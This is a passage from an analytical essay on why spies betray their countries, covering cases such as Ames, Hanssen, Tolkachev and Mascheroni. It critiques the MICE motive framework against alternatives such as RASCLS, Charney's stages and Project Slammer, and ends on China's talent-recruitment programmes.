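On June 13 Ames carried five to seven pounds of CIA messages out of headquarters in plastic bags and handed them over, asking for nothing in return. The messages identified more than ten of the most important CIA and FBI sources. Taylor and Snow estimate that his spying led to ten or more deaths. Nine years later Ames was still puzzled by what he had done. He told DeConcini that after taking the $50,000 he realised he had crossed a line and could not step back, and that he had gone about "as if I were sleepwalking."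 He also gave two practical reasons, which were that he knew the KGB would pay him as much as he could ever use and that he worried one of the sources might learn about him and tell the CIA.

Debt therefore explains the April letter much better than the June delivery, because by June he already had enough cash to pay what he owed. By then he wanted wealth and safety. That autumn the KGB told him it had set aside $2 million for him. On a salary of less than $70,000, he bought a Jaguar and paid $540,000 in cash for a house. He let colleagues think the money came from Rosario's family.

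Money explains Hanssen's case least well. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003) drew on long interviews with him and more than 200 interviews with other people. It concluded that greed, ideology, career disappointment and resentment "do not apply to Hanssen or do not fully explain his conduct." The investigators gave more weight to traits he had before he joined the FBI: low self-esteem, a wish to prove himself cleverer than others, and a fascination with spies since childhood. They also found that he expected to get away with it, and that the FBI gave him almost no reason to think otherwise. In 25 years it never gave him a polygraph test or asked him to fill in a financial disclosure form.

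Money still mattered to him. The GRU paid him at least $21,000 before his wife caught him reading one of its messages in the basement in 1981. He confessed to a priest and said he gave money to charity, as the priest suggested. The KGB paid him at least $500,000 between 1985 and 1991. He kept as much as $100,000 at a time in a gym bag in his closet, and spent some of the money on school fees, an extension to his house and a Mercedes for a stripper.

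His last return to spying is the best evidence that he spied for money. His mother had given him more than $94,000 in the mid-1990s, but in 1997 she told him she was running out of money. Two years later, with credit card debts, car loans and tuition to pay, he wrote to the Russians again. He said he wanted about $100,000 to tide him over until he retired. But he had also just found, on the FBI's computer system, that investigators hunting for a Russian spy suspected a CIA officer instead of him. He wanted to warn the Russians about the case, and said it offered the excitement he craved. Even for this return, the Office of the Inspector General lists both his finances and his discovery of the case as causes.

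### Pride and resentment

Pride can mean resentment of an employer or a high opinion of one's own cleverness, and the evidence for each differs in these cases. If resentment of the CIA or FBI had made Ames and Hanssen spy, the slights should have come before the spying began.

Career frustration does not fit the timing of either man's spying well. In Turkey in 1972, Ames's superiors judged him unsuited to field work, and in Mexico his drinking and late paperwork brought weak appraisals. But in the job he held when he wrote to the KGB, his supervisor rated his work excellent. He told DeConcini that his career had stalled in Rome, but by then he was already spying. Hanssen first volunteered to spy eight months after he got the counterintelligence work he had wanted. His career ran into serious trouble only in the early 1990s, after he had sold most of the secrets he would ever sell.

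The evidence that these spies took pride in their own cleverness is better. Ames called his first approach "a very clever plan." Walker boasted that K-Mart had better security than the Navy. Hanssen's colleagues had the impression that he thought himself their intellectual superior, and for two decades he deceived the people whose job was to catch spies. He never told the KGB his name and signed himself "Ramon Garcia". This was a sensible precaution, but it meant that a man who wanted recognition could enjoy the KGB's praise only under an alias.

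Edward Lee Howard was much more clearly motivated by resentment. The CIA hired him in 1981 and briefed him on its Moscow operations, then abruptly dismissed him in 1983 after he made damaging admissions in a polygraph test. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, he grew more bitter over the following year and decided to retaliate by betraying operations to the KGB. In September 1985, after the FBI confronted him, he evaded its surveillance and fled, eventually settling in the Soviet Union. Edwin Moore, another former CIA employee, was angry that he had not been promoted. He collected ten boxes of classified documents and tried to sell them to Soviet diplomats.

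William Kampiles acted out of hurt pride and fantasy. He joined the CIA in a junior post in 1977 but failed to become a case officer, who recruits and runs agents. He stole a manual for the KH-11 spy satellite and sold it to the Soviets in Greece for $3,000. He planned to get the KGB to recruit him and then tell the CIA, which he expected to recognize his potential as a case officer and use him as a double agent. He was sentenced to 40 years in prison. The manual was worth far more than $3,000, so he either knew little about its value or cared more about the adventure.

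Taylor and Snow count disgruntlement as the primary motive in only 2.9% of their cases, or four people. That figure probably understates its role, because money is easier to see in a court file than wounded pride, and an employee who wants revenge usually asks for money as well. They also attribute some cases to disgruntlement instead of greed when people sold secrets because they resented low pay, so someone else could classify the same cases differently.

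### Debt and friendship among engineers

Polish intelligence recruited William Bell, a radar engineer at Hughes Aircraft in California, in the late 1970s, when he was short of money after a divorce. He had become friends with a younger neighbour, Marian Zacharski, who played tennis with him and sold Polish machinery, but was also a Polish intelligence officer. Between 1978 and 1981 Bell gave the Poles classified documents on radar and missile systems for about $110,000. When FBI agents confronted him, he confessed, then helped them collect evidence against Zacharski. Bell was sentenced to eight years and Zacharski to life, though the United States sent Zacharski home in a prisoner exchange in 1985.

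Bell later told an interviewer that he had no sympathy for the Polish government and that Zacharski "had found a fool who needed money," as Taylor and Snow quote him. Bell had an interest in making himself look like a victim, because he was hoping for a lighter sentence when he agreed to cooperate, but the description is still believable. His debts gave Zacharski an opening, but Bell might not have spied without the friendship, since a stranger offering money for radar documents might have alarmed him in a way that a tennis partner did not.

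Jonathan Toebbe, a nuclear engineer who worked on submarine reactors for the US Navy, turned to spying on his own initiative. In April 2020 he mailed a sample of restricted documents to a foreign government, reportedly Brazil's, with an offer to sell more. That government gave the package to the FBI. Toebbe proposed selling the whole collection for $5 million, and an undercover agent posing as the government's representative paid him $100,000 in cryptocurrency. Toebbe left memory cards at agreed hiding places, with one card inside a peanut butter sandwich, while his wife Diana, a teacher, kept watch. Both pleaded guilty, and in November 2022 a judge sentenced him to a little over 19 years in prison.

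Toebbe's letters were about price, method and safety, except where he imagined meeting his contact one day to laugh about their exploits over a bottle of wine. He seems to have wanted an appreciative audience too. At his sentencing he said that stress and drink had affected his judgment, and that he had believed his family was in danger and democracy was collapsing. That fear, if real, is compatible with the sale, since $5 million would have helped him move his family abroad. But neither fear nor money gave him a reason to think the foreign government deserved the secrets.

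Toebbe acted three decades after the Cold War ended, yet his case looks very much like Cavanagh's, down to the undercover buyer. The similarity fits poorly with any account in which spying for money belongs to one period and is later replaced by recruitment by states.

### How often blackmail worked

Blackmail, common in spy fiction, is rare among known American spies. Taylor and Snow found four cases among the 139 spies they studied, dated 1951, 1960, 1970 and 1984. They argue that novelists and scriptwriters have greatly exaggerated the "honey trap", in which an intelligence service uses sex to attract a target and then, if necessary, threatens to expose them.

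Roy Rhodes, an Army sergeant who ran the garage at the US embassy in Moscow, is one of the best-documented victims of a honey trap. In late 1951, before his wife joined him, he spent a drunken evening with two Russian mechanics and woke up beside a Russian woman. She later told him she was pregnant, and Soviet officers used the affair to make him answer questions about the embassy and his past training. They also paid him between $2,500 and $3,000. Rhodes testified to all this at the 1957 trial of Rudolf Abel, a Soviet spy in New York. A court martial then sentenced him to five years' hard labour.

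Irvin Scarbeck, a diplomat at the US embassy in Warsaw, was having an affair with a young Polish woman in 1960 when Polish agents burst in and photographed them. The agents threatened to expose him and imprison her. He gave them embassy documents, and after his conviction in 1961 a judge sentenced him to 30 years, later reduced to ten. Scarbeck's case is closer to pure coercion than Rhodes's, because the threat came first and fear for the woman seems to have been a major reason he complied.

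Neither man had much technical information to give, but John Vassall, a British naval clerk, did. Soviet intelligence photographed him with other men in Moscow in the mid-1950s, when British law made homosexual acts a crime, and threatened to expose him. He then copied documents about British radar, torpedoes and anti-submarine equipment. He also took regular payments and lived well on them until his arrest in 1962, so money may have kept him spying after blackmail got him started.

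Richard Miller, an FBI agent in Los Angeles, is harder to classify. His marriage was failing and the bureau had twice suspended him for being overweight. In May 1984 he began an affair with Svetlana Ogorodnikov, a Soviet émigrée who told him she was a KGB major. He gave her a classified document, and prosecutors said he wanted $65,000 in gold and cash. Miller claimed he had been trying to infiltrate the KGB on his own initiative. Two judges thought the KGB had exploited his emotional needs. Taylor and Snow list him under ingratiation (the wish to please someone) rather than blackmail. His alleged price suggests he also wanted the money.

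Four cases out of 139 may understate how common coercion was. The count leaves out people who reported threats to security officers, and Taylor and Snow suspect that a list of failed attempts would be much longer. It also leaves out people who gave in and were never caught. But spies who were caught had good reason to say they had been forced, since coercion might reduce their sentences. Few made that claim or could support it, which is fairly good evidence that Americans seldom began spying because of blackmail.

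Ames's account suggests one reason. He told DeConcini that after he took the first $50,000, he did not fear that the KGB would threaten to expose him, because he had read its guidance to its officers. If a source offered a single deal, officers were to take it and not push for more. A frightened source may confess to his own security service, while one who is enjoying the money has reason to come back. Taylor and Snow add that intelligence officers learn to introduce money as early as possible, and to get a signed receipt, because this makes the relationship something like a contract.

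Even a spy who had volunteered could come under pressure to continue. Nobody threatened Ames, but his first sale had put him in danger of life imprisonment, and by June 1985 he was betraying other people partly to avoid discovery. This kind of pressure was probably far more common than the figure for blackmail indicates, although it explains why people continued spying more than why they started.

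### Tolkachev and the meaning of payment

Adolf Tolkachev designed radar systems at a military research institute in Moscow and gave the CIA thousands of pages about Soviet aircraft and weapons. He demanded large payments, which would group him with Walker and Ames, but the rest of the evidence suggests that he had a different motive.

Tolkachev struggled to get the CIA to accept him. In January 1977 he put a note through the car window of the CIA's Moscow chief at a petrol station, but the agency suspected a KGB trap and ignored it. Royden (2003), in *Tolkachev, A Worthy Successor to Penkovsky*, recounts six more approaches over the next 14 months. Once, he stood at a bus stop holding two pieces of plywood with the last digits of his telephone number on them for a passing American to read. He wrote that he had spent "hours and hours roaming the streets" looking for diplomatic cars. From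 December 1977 his notes contained technical intelligence, including 11 handwritten pages in March 1978, when he gave his name.

The CIA telephoned him that month but did not meet him until New Year's Day 1979. At the meeting, he handed over 91 pages of notes, and a case officer gave him some money as a sign of good faith. By then he had risked his life for two years without pay. That spring, American military analysts said his information had saved them up to five years of research and development.

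Tolkachev does not seem to have needed the money. He earned about 350 rubles a month including his secrecy bonus, nearly three times the average Soviet salary, and his wife, an engineer at the same institute, earned about the same. He told his case officers that a key reason he worked against the Soviet state was its treatment of his wife's parents. The authorities had executed her mother in 1938, under Stalin, and held her father in a labour camp for years. He also named the dissidents Alexander Solzhenitsyn and Andrei Sakharov as influences. A CIA review of David Hoffman's book about him, *The Billion Dollar Spy*, describes him as wanting to do the Soviet Union as much damage as he could.

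Yet he bargained hard over pay. He knew that the Americans had rewarded Viktor Belenko, a Soviet pilot who flew a MiG-25 fighter to Japan in 1976, well, and he expected them to value him accordingly. He said he wanted large sums chiefly as proof that they appreciated his work. The CIA put most of the money in an account outside the Soviet Union, since spending it in Moscow would have given him away. He told the agency that his wife would not ask about "reasonable sums." He also asked for Western rock records for his son and a suicide pill in case of capture.

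This account has weaknesses. Royden wrote it as a CIA officer, from the agency's own files, and the agency would prefer to remember one of its best agents as an enemy of tyranny. Tolkachev himself had reason to present his motives to the Americans in a good light. His family's suffering was also decades old by 1977, so it does not explain why he acted then. And he could have meant the early intelligence as a free sample, as Ames did when he gave away a few names to show that he was genuine. But if Tolkachev had mainly wanted money, he would have had little reason to keep risking execution, after a year of being ignored, for a reward he could hardly spend.

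The cases of Tolkachev and Ames show that payment alone reveals little about a spy's motive. Ames asked for no money on the day he did the most damage, because he knew the KGB would reward him anyway. Tolkachev asked for a great deal and apparently cared most about the respect it represented. Their situations before they first offered to spy are more revealing. Ames was in debt, and although he told the court in 1994 that he had come to disagree with American foreign and security policy, he blamed financial pressure for his first approach to the KGB. Tolkachev had a comfortable salary and a family history that gave him cause to hate the Soviet government.

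The KGB arrested Tolkachev in June 1985, and the Soviet authorities executed him the following year. According to the CIA's *Adolf Tolkachev* (2008), suspicion fell first on Howard, who had been due to handle him in Moscow, and later evidence showed that Ames had betrayed Tolkachev too.

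## The MICE framework and the case against single-motive labels

Ames and Tolkachev both asked for money, so anyone sorting spies with MICE (money, ideology, compromise and ego) could put both under the same letter. Critics say spies are grouped this way too often. They argue that a single label hides how motives combine and doesn't explain why someone with a long-standing motive acts on it in a particular year.

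### Where MICE comes from and who uses it

Nobody has established who invented the acronym. Charney and Irvin (2016), in *The Psychology of Espionage*, trace it to a 1988 memoir by Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who defected to the United States in 1979, though they suspect the idea was already common. Petkus (2010), in *Ethics of Human Intelligence Operations*, calls the origin uncertain and quotes Leo D. Carl, who compiled a dictionary of intelligence terms, as saying it was a KGB acronym. Both accounts could be true, because Levchenko may have published a list his colleagues already used. But the letters spell a word only in English. The Russian word for money, *dengi*, begins with a D, so even if the KGB taught the same list, the acronym probably came from someone writing or speaking in English.

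Recruiters use MICE to work out what would persuade a particular person to start spying, while investigators use it to work out why someone has spied, or whether a volunteer who turns up at an embassy is genuine. An offer can succeed without being the reason a person spies. Suppose an intelligence service pays for an engineer's daughter to study abroad, and the engineer, who already despises his government, begins handing over designs. The recruiter was right to offer the money, but an investigator who later finds the payments and records "greed" is wrong about the engineer's motive.

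In 1942 the Office of Strategic Services, the CIA's wartime predecessor, gave its trainees a list of recruiting advice that ended with "DO NOT TRY TO BUY PEOPLE". Burkett writes in *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal, that this rule lost much of its force during the Cold War. He says the average CIA officer today would explain why people spy with the four words of MICE, and would think of money first.

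### RASCLS

Burkett objects that MICE trains officers to look for weaknesses and then use them for control. He cites Christopher Felix, an operations officer after the Second World War, who repeatedly saw American colleagues cut off an agent's funds to enforce discipline. When this worked, Felix thought, it turned the agent into a "mere pensioner" whose information was often unreliable. Burkett would replace MICE with RASCLS, six principles of persuasion from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who studied how salespeople, fundraisers and confidence tricksters get others to agree:

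| Principle | The idea | How a recruiter might use it |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocation | People feel bound to return a favour | Help the target with a visa, then ask for something small |
| Authority | People tend to comply with someone who seems powerful | Claim the power to hire well-paid consultants |
| Scarcity | A chance seems more valuable when it may vanish | Warn that superiors will end the contact unless they see proof of the target's usefulness |
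| Commitment and consistency | People try to act in line with what they have already said or done | Obtain an internal telephone directory, then ask for closely held secrets |
| Liking | People agree more readily with those they like and resemble | Build on shared interests until the target feels that only the officer understands him |
| Social proof | In unfamiliar situations people copy others | Tell a nervous target about people who made the same choice |

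One of Burkett's examples is Pyotr Popov, a Soviet military intelligence officer who began selling secrets to the Americans in Vienna in 1953. Popov was supporting a wife and a mistress, and an analyst using MICE would probably attribute his spying to money alone. Burkett adds that Popov's case officer, George Kisevalter, reminded Popov of an older brother who had opposed the Soviet regime. Kisevalter also helped Popov look competent at his job and encouraged his belief that the state had betrayed Russia's peasants.

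Burkett relies on Cialdini's experiments with members of the public and on a few famous spies whose stories he already knew, and did not test the principles on a sample of agents. In one of Cialdini's anecdotes, a Boy Scout offers him a five-dollar circus ticket and, when he hesitates, sells him two one-dollar chocolate bars that he doesn't want. An officer can use the same trick by asking for something dangerous and then settling for less. But an agent risks his life rather than two dollars, so the anecdote is weak evidence that the trick works in espionage.

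RASCLS is also less useful for explaining why volunteers start, because they have usually decided to act before they meet a recruiter. It can help explain why they continue, since people who have sacrificed a lot for a decision tend to defend it.

### Failure, crisis and stress

Government researchers began by adding more labels. A 1992 PERSEREC study of 120 American spies divided ego into disgruntlement or revenge, ingratiation, and thrills or self-importance. These labels are more precise than "ego", but one label still doesn't cover every spy's motives. Michael Walker, for example, testified that he spied both for money and to please his father.

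David Charney, a psychiatrist, looked for what spies with different motives have in common. He thinks people decide to spy because of "an intolerable sense of personal failure, as privately defined by that person". On this view, a well-paid official who seems successful to everyone else can still be at risk. Charney describes ten stages in a spy's life. An experience sensitises the person, stress builds, and a crisis ends in the decision to spy. After being recruited, the spy feels remorse, then begins an active career that may include dormant periods. The last stages are the run-up to arrest, the arrest and its aftermath, and brooding in jail. Charney believes that at some of these stages a spy who feels trapped might confess if the authorities gave him a good enough reason.

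The article names three spies whom Charney interviewed: Hanssen, the FBI agent Earl Pitts and Brian Regan, a former Air Force intelligence analyst. He met them as a member of their defence teams, which made them less guarded, according to his biographical note. It also gave them a reason to offer the most sympathetic version of events, since he was there to help their case. The theory is also very hard to disprove, because only the spy can say what counts as failure, and an investigator could find a private disappointment in almost anyone's life.

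Wilder gives more weight to character. In her account, personality, crisis and opportunity reinforce one another, because people with serious flaws tend to lose more jobs and relationships than most, and each crisis further weakens their judgment. Opportunity means having both secrets to sell and a customer who seems safe. She applies this to Jonathan Pollard, a US Navy analyst who spied for Israel from 1984 and said he was doing the duty of a loyal Israeli soldier. Someone using MICE might well classify his motive as ideology. Wilder notes that he told fellow students at Stanford that he worked for Mossad, and later claimed in a job interview that the Irish Republican Army had kidnapped his fiancée. She sees his talk of martyrdom as more of the same fantasy. That is plausible, though someone who tells grandiose lies can also be sincerely attached to a country.

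Wilder's evidence comes from case studies of people who were caught. She concedes that these cases are too few to predict statistically who will spy, and that warning signs look more obvious in hindsight.

Shaw and Sellers, in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (2015), add the employer's response to the explanation. Their path begins with a predisposition, such as a psychiatric disorder, a history of breaking rules or risky contacts. Personal, professional or financial stress then produces behaviour that worries colleagues. The organisation ignores this behaviour or makes matters worse, for instance through a humiliating dismissal, and the employee acts. One of their examples is Thomas Dolce, a civilian Army analyst who passed documents to South Africa, apparently out of sympathy for the country. That motive would make him another ideological spy, but Dolce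 told an interviewer that he had been "a real mess" and had done most of his spying during the three years when his wife was dying of cancer.

Shaw and Sellers combine studies of spies with studies of people who sabotaged computer systems or attacked banks' networks. In one study, 92% of insiders had suffered at least one bad experience at work before giving a foreign government protected information. In another, 20 of 24 convicted spies had trouble with alcohol. Neither figure has a comparison group. Most people have had a poor appraisal or a difficult colleague at some point, so the 92% may be close to the rate among loyal employees. The claim that the steps come in roughly this order relies on an unpublished manuscript, and Shaw and Sellers list the order as something for researchers to test. They also acknowledge that nobody has firmly established a way to predict which insiders will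 do harm.

### What imprisoned spies told Project Slammer

Project Slammer's researchers conducted far more interviews than Charney did. Wilder dates the project to 1983, while Charney and Irvin link it to a Pentagon review that followed Walker's arrest in 1985. The interviewers began with 30 prisoners who agreed to hours of testing and discussion, and the total eventually passed 40. They also spoke to people who had known the spies.

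Few of the results are public, but the Intelligence Community Staff's *Project SLAMMER Interim Report* (1990) summarises how a typical spy saw himself when he began. He thought he was special and deserved better. His options seemed to narrow until espionage looked reasonable, and he regarded it as a crime without victims. He also found security easy to get around, and concluded from this that the information couldn't be very important. Almost none had planned to spy before they reached a position of trust. Some later wanted to stop but didn't know how to approach the authorities without going to prison, which supports Charney's idea that a spy may be ready to confess. A debtor and a true believer could both have had these thoughts, so none of the MICE categories describes them.

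At that stage the researchers had studied only men, most of them volunteers, and the staff called the findings a work in progress. The researchers relied on prisoners' hindsight and had no comparable interviews with honest employees, many of whom presumably also think they deserve better. The public text is a transcription by a group that campaigns against polygraph tests. The transcription seems trustworthy because it includes the finding that the polygraph was the most consistently effective security measure, which the group had no reason to invent.

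The agencies were wary of letting outsiders conduct their own interviews. In *Project Slammer* (2013), a declassified CIA memo, an official hopes to "exercise a subtle control over interviews" with the prisoners. *Turning a blind eye to spies* (1994), in Harper's, reported that a former counterintelligence official had leaked a later Slammer report because he felt the agencies were ignoring its lessons. That report covered warning signs that colleagues could have noticed.

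### Mascheroni and the supposed Venezuelan official

Pedro Leonardo Mascheroni, an Argentine-born physicist and US citizen, worked at the Los Alamos laboratory from 1979 and had access to nuclear weapons data. He wanted the laboratory to pursue fusion energy with a hydrogen fluoride laser, but the laboratory's managers preferred other designs, and he lost his job in 1987 or 1988. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy group founded by atomic scientists, published a newsletter that accused laboratory officials of spreading falsehoods and using secrecy to stifle independent thought. Mascheroni spent the next two decades promoting his laser to Congress, scientists and journalists. The plan won some high-level endorsements, according to The Tech's *Zeal for dream drove scientist in secrets case* (2010), but the government never adopted it.

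In 2007 Mascheroni failed to get a congressional hearing on the management of the nuclear stockpile. The indictment quotes him as saying that without one, "the American government is going to be my enemy really", as reported in FAS's *Former Los Alamos Physicist Charged with Selling Nuke Info*. The Lincoln Daily News (2010) says he began approaching other countries after congressional staff rejected his ideas. In March 2008 he told an undercover FBI agent posing as a Venezuelan official that he could help Venezuela build a bomb within ten years.

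That July the undercover agent gave him 12 questions, supposedly from Venezuelan scientists and soldiers. In November Mascheroni left a disk at an agreed hiding place. It held a coded 132-page document entitled "A Deterrence Program for Venezuela". His wife Marjorie, a technical writer still working at Los Alamos, had edited it. The Department of Justice (2010) alleged, when it announced the indictment, that he set his fee at $793,000. In June 2009 he collected $20,000 in cash and another list of questions.

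Mascheroni pleaded guilty in 2013, admitting that he had passed on nuclear weapons data in November 2008 and July 2009 with reason to believe it would benefit Venezuela. In January 2015 a judge sentenced him to five years in prison. His wife had already received a year and a day. Prosecutors never alleged that Venezuela had sought or received any secrets, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Los Alamos National Laboratory Scientist Sentenced to Prison* (2015).

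Three of the four MICE motives could apply to Mascheroni: money, ideology and ego. Nothing supports the fourth, compromise. NHPR's *U.S. Nuclear Scientist Caught In FBI Sting Is Jailed For Espionage* (2015) describes recordings in which he bragged to his wife that the secrets would make him wealthy. "I'm going to be the boss with money and power," he said, which suggests ego as well as money. He also made a political argument, telling the undercover agent that 40 nuclear weapons, built over a decade, would stop the United States from invading Venezuela. This sounds like Hall's fear of an American monopoly, but it is weaker evidence of conviction because Mascheroni was talking to someone he thought was a customer.

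MICE has no obvious category for Mascheroni's twenty-year ambition to build his laser. On one recording he says his programme has two targets, nuclear weapons and commercial energy, according to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *Watch Pedro Leonardo Mascheroni Of Los Alamos On Video Offering Nuclear Weapons*. He may have seen Venezuela's government as one that would finally let him build the laser. In that case the fee was partly a means to that end, and labelling his motive as money would miss why he sought out a foreign government.

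MICE also doesn't explain the timing, since Mascheroni had his knowledge and his grievance by the late 1980s, and the charges concern only what he did from 2007. Wilder's account explains it better. His failure to get a hearing looks like a crisis, and the undercover agent supplied a customer who seemed safe. One of the proposed bombs was supposed to knock out New York's electricity without killing anyone, which fits the grandiosity she describes. Hugh DeWitt, a physicist who knew Mascheroni, called him "a gullible nut" in an interview that the Deccan Herald carried. But other experts had taken his laser seriously, so his faith in it was not simply a delusion. And because the FBI created the opportunity, nobody can know whether he would ever have found a real buyer.

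Charney's theory also fits the timing, since Mascheroni had lost his job and then his campaign. But Mascheroni seems to have thought the failure was the laboratory's rather than his own. He also showed little sign of morning-after remorse, since he delivered more data eight months after the first disk. Charney could answer that blaming the laboratory was Mascheroni's way of coping with a sense of failure. That may be right, but the same could be said of anyone who blames an employer.

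The critical path is useful up to the point when Mascheroni left Los Alamos. Losing his job was a stressor, and Shaw and Sellers would ask whether the laboratory handled it badly. After that he had no supervisor to notice anything, although his wife had one. His most visible behaviour was lobbying, which is legal, and a security office that treated it as a warning sign would have to suspect every stubborn dissident. Shaw and Sellers also count immigration from places associated with an adversary as a possible indicator. Mascheroni was born in Argentina, but that country had nothing to do with this case, and being born abroad is not evidence of intent.

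RASCLS is most useful for understanding what the undercover agent did. He had authority because he posed as an official who could offer a government's attention. A list of questions turned Mascheroni's talk into a written commitment, and the $20,000 arrived a month before Mascheroni's second delivery. These steps may have drawn Mascheroni further in, but he already wanted a foreign sponsor.

Slammer's findings match the way Mascheroni's options narrowed from the laboratory to Congress to foreign governments. They also match his wife's involvement, since the interviewers found that spies often confided in people close to them and sometimes recruited them. Unlike Slammer's prisoners, who did not think of themselves as traitors, Mascheroni said on a recording, "I'm not an American anymore."

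### The defence of MICE

Much of the criticism of MICE applies more to careless users than to the framework itself, which is a checklist and doesn't require anyone to choose a single letter. Petkus, who organises his own study around MICE, says that it does not cover every motive and that the main motive is often mixed with others. He suggests that many agents who take money are really driven by anger at a system that has hurt their pride. He discusses Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for Britain and the United States in the early 1960s and called himself a soldier for freedom. Penkovsky also asked for a general's commission in the US Army, and his father's service on the anti-Bolshevik side in the Russian civil war had blocked his promotion. Someone using MICE sensibly would record both ideology and ego as his motives.

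A short list is also practical when an officer has to decide quickly what to ask a stranger who offers secrets at an embassy. Each letter of MICE gives the officer something to check: debts, political history, threats to the family, a quarrel at work. Charney's stages require long interviews with someone who has already confessed or been caught, and the critical path depends on personnel and medical records. The alternatives also reuse much of MICE. The crisis in Wilder's account may be a looming bankruptcy, and a recruiter who uses scarcity often offers the target a brief chance to act on his political beliefs.

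An analyst who can assign a spy any combination of the MICE motives can never be wrong. Charney and Irvin suggest that every motive except coercion could be classed as ego, since money and belief are both ways of expressing it. If so, the categories would hardly distinguish one spy from another.

MICE would be more informative if analysts dated the evidence for each motive and noted whether it came from before or after the first contact. In Mascheroni's case, the rejection of his laser would come first, then his anger at the government in 2007, and his boasts about wealth only once he thought he had a buyer. Analysts would still have to add professional ambition to the list, because neither money nor ego quite describes a scientist's desire for somewhere to do his work.

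## Career offers by states as the new route to technical secrets

A state that wants foreign technology can offer scientists a place to do their own work and the money for it, which Mascheroni spent two decades looking for. Many states do this openly. Some people think this is now the main way governments obtain technical knowledge from abroad, because a recruit can just change jobs without meeting a handler or thinking of himself as a traitor.

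Fuchs could write down the principle of the plutonium bomb, but much of what makes a laboratory good is experience that scientists carry in their heads, such as knowing which designs failed or how to get an unreliable instrument to work. A scientist who changes jobs brings that experience along, adds to it for years and passes it on to students. The old employer usually can't object, since people may generally take their skills to a new job. The recruiting state also doesn't have to find a Communist, a debtor or someone with a grudge, because ordinary ambition is enough, perhaps combined with a wish to go home.

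*Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the career of the quantum physicist Duan Luming. He joined a Chinese Academy of Sciences talent program in 2001 while he was a postdoctoral researcher at Caltech. In 2010, as a professor at the University of Michigan, he helped set up a quantum research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and in 2018 he resigned his Michigan chair for a post at Tsinghua. None of these moves is a crime in itself.

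The argument therefore explains the movement of knowledge better than it explains betrayal. A physicist who publishes her results and then takes a better job has not betrayed anyone. A career offer leads to betrayal only when the recruit hands over something its owner has not released, or hides a second job from an employer or funder who is entitled to know about it.

### From first contact to contract

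Researchers have studied China's recruitment programs more closely than any other country's. Strider's *The Los Alamos Club* (2022), a report by an American company that sells intelligence about such recruitment, counts more than 470 programs run by the central government, provinces, cities and individual institutions. The best known, the Thousand Talents Plan, began in 2008 under the Communist Party's Organization Department, which controls party appointments. By 2017 it had recruited more than 7,000 people, according to the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations in *Threats to the U.S. Research Enterprise* (2019).

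Recruiters look first for expertise. Khang (2025), who works for Strider, told a US congressional commission that Chinese recruiters are much more likely to contact people who are visibly expert in a technology listed in Made in China 2025, the country's industrial plan. Soviet officers approached Nunn May partly because of his politics, but a talent recruiter can find candidates by reading journals, without knowing their beliefs.

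The first contact may be an advertisement, an invitation to lecture or a message from a former colleague. A Chinese university or company then usually sponsors the candidate's application. Secrets can be at risk even at this stage, because a candidate may try to impress the reviewers by promising work that belongs to an employer. Xiaorong You, a chemical engineer, sought Thousand Talents money for a venture in China to make coatings for drinks cans. *United States of America v. Xiaorong You* (Boggs, 2023), the ruling on her appeal, describes how a jury convicted her of stealing trade secrets from her former employers.

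Successful applicants sign a contract. According to Strider, the Thousand Talents Plan paid each recruit 1 million yuan (about $155,000), plus 3 to 5 million yuan for research. A youth branch for scientists under 40, added in 2011, paid 500,000 yuan, plus 1 to 3 million yuan for research, and came with a post at a Chinese institution. Some recruits moved to China for good, while others kept their jobs abroad and worked in China for part of the year.

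American officials worried most about the recruits who kept their foreign jobs. The Senate subcommittee found that some contracts had secrecy clauses and that some could not be ended by the recruit without the Chinese side's permission. It also described "shadow labs", where recruits repeated in China the research that US agencies were paying for at home. Strider adds that recruits often had to host and train visiting researchers from China, which gave the program a steady supply of new candidates. In 2001, before the plan began, five Chinese ministries listed seven services for which scholars abroad could be rewarded, including part-time work in China, training people for Chinese employers and doing research overseas for Chinese firms to commercialise.

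The subcommittee was looking for abuses, so its examples may be worse than the usual contract. The secrecy clauses are still hard to defend, because a university that is merely hiring a part-time professor has little innocent reason to stop him from telling his main employer about the job.

China stopped promoting the Thousand Talents Plan in 2018, while US investigators were looking into its members. Two years later it revived the plan under a new name and format, according to a Reuters investigation carried by The Japan Times (2023). Reuters relied on three people with knowledge of the matter and more than 500 government documents. The new program, Qiming ("enlightenment"), offered signing bonuses, typically of 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000), and help with buying a home. South China Morning Post's *Tech war* noted that recruiters advertised it on LinkedIn and on Zhihu, a Chinese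 question-and-answer site. But Qiming's organisers did not publish the names of its winners, and central government websites did not mention the program.

Reuters' sources attributed this silence to the fact that some of the fields Qiming recruits in, such as semiconductors, are "sensitive" or "classified". The Chinese authorities did not answer questions about Qiming, according to the Taipei Times (2023) report on the same investigation. They had earlier said that the Thousand Talents Plan was meant to build an innovative economy and help talented people move, while respecting intellectual property. Qiming's low profile is weak evidence of wrongdoing by its recruits, because the American investigations had also given honest applicants a reason to avoid publicity.

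### Strider's count of the Los Alamos Club

In 2017 the South China Morning Post reported that so many former Los Alamos scientists were working at Chinese universities and institutes that people called them the "Los Alamos Club". The newspaper did not know how many there were. The company Strider tried to count them from public sources such as university web pages, official notices, job advertisements and patents, many of them in Chinese. Strider's customers are organisations that fear this kind of recruitment, so it has a commercial interest in making the threat look large.

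Strider traced at least 162 scientists who had worked at the laboratory and returned to China between 1987 and 2021. Fifteen had been permanent staff, 98 postdoctoral researchers and 49 visiting scholars. At least 59 won places in the Thousand Talents Plan or its youth branch, and their numbers peaked between 2013 and 2016.

Chen Shiyi, an expert on turbulence, spent the 1990s at Los Alamos. He later directed a laboratory at Peking University that, in Strider's account, was key to developing China's hypersonic glide vehicle, a weapon that manoeuvres at more than five times the speed of sound. From 2015 to 2020 he was president of the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, where he successfully recruited people with Los Alamos connections. At least 15 Los Alamos alumni worked there when Strider published its study. One of them, Shan Xiaowen, ran a centre that built a prototype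 drone with civil and military uses. Elsewhere, He Guowei, a former visiting scholar at Los Alamos, led a team that modelled the turbulence submarines create, which can help designers make them quieter.

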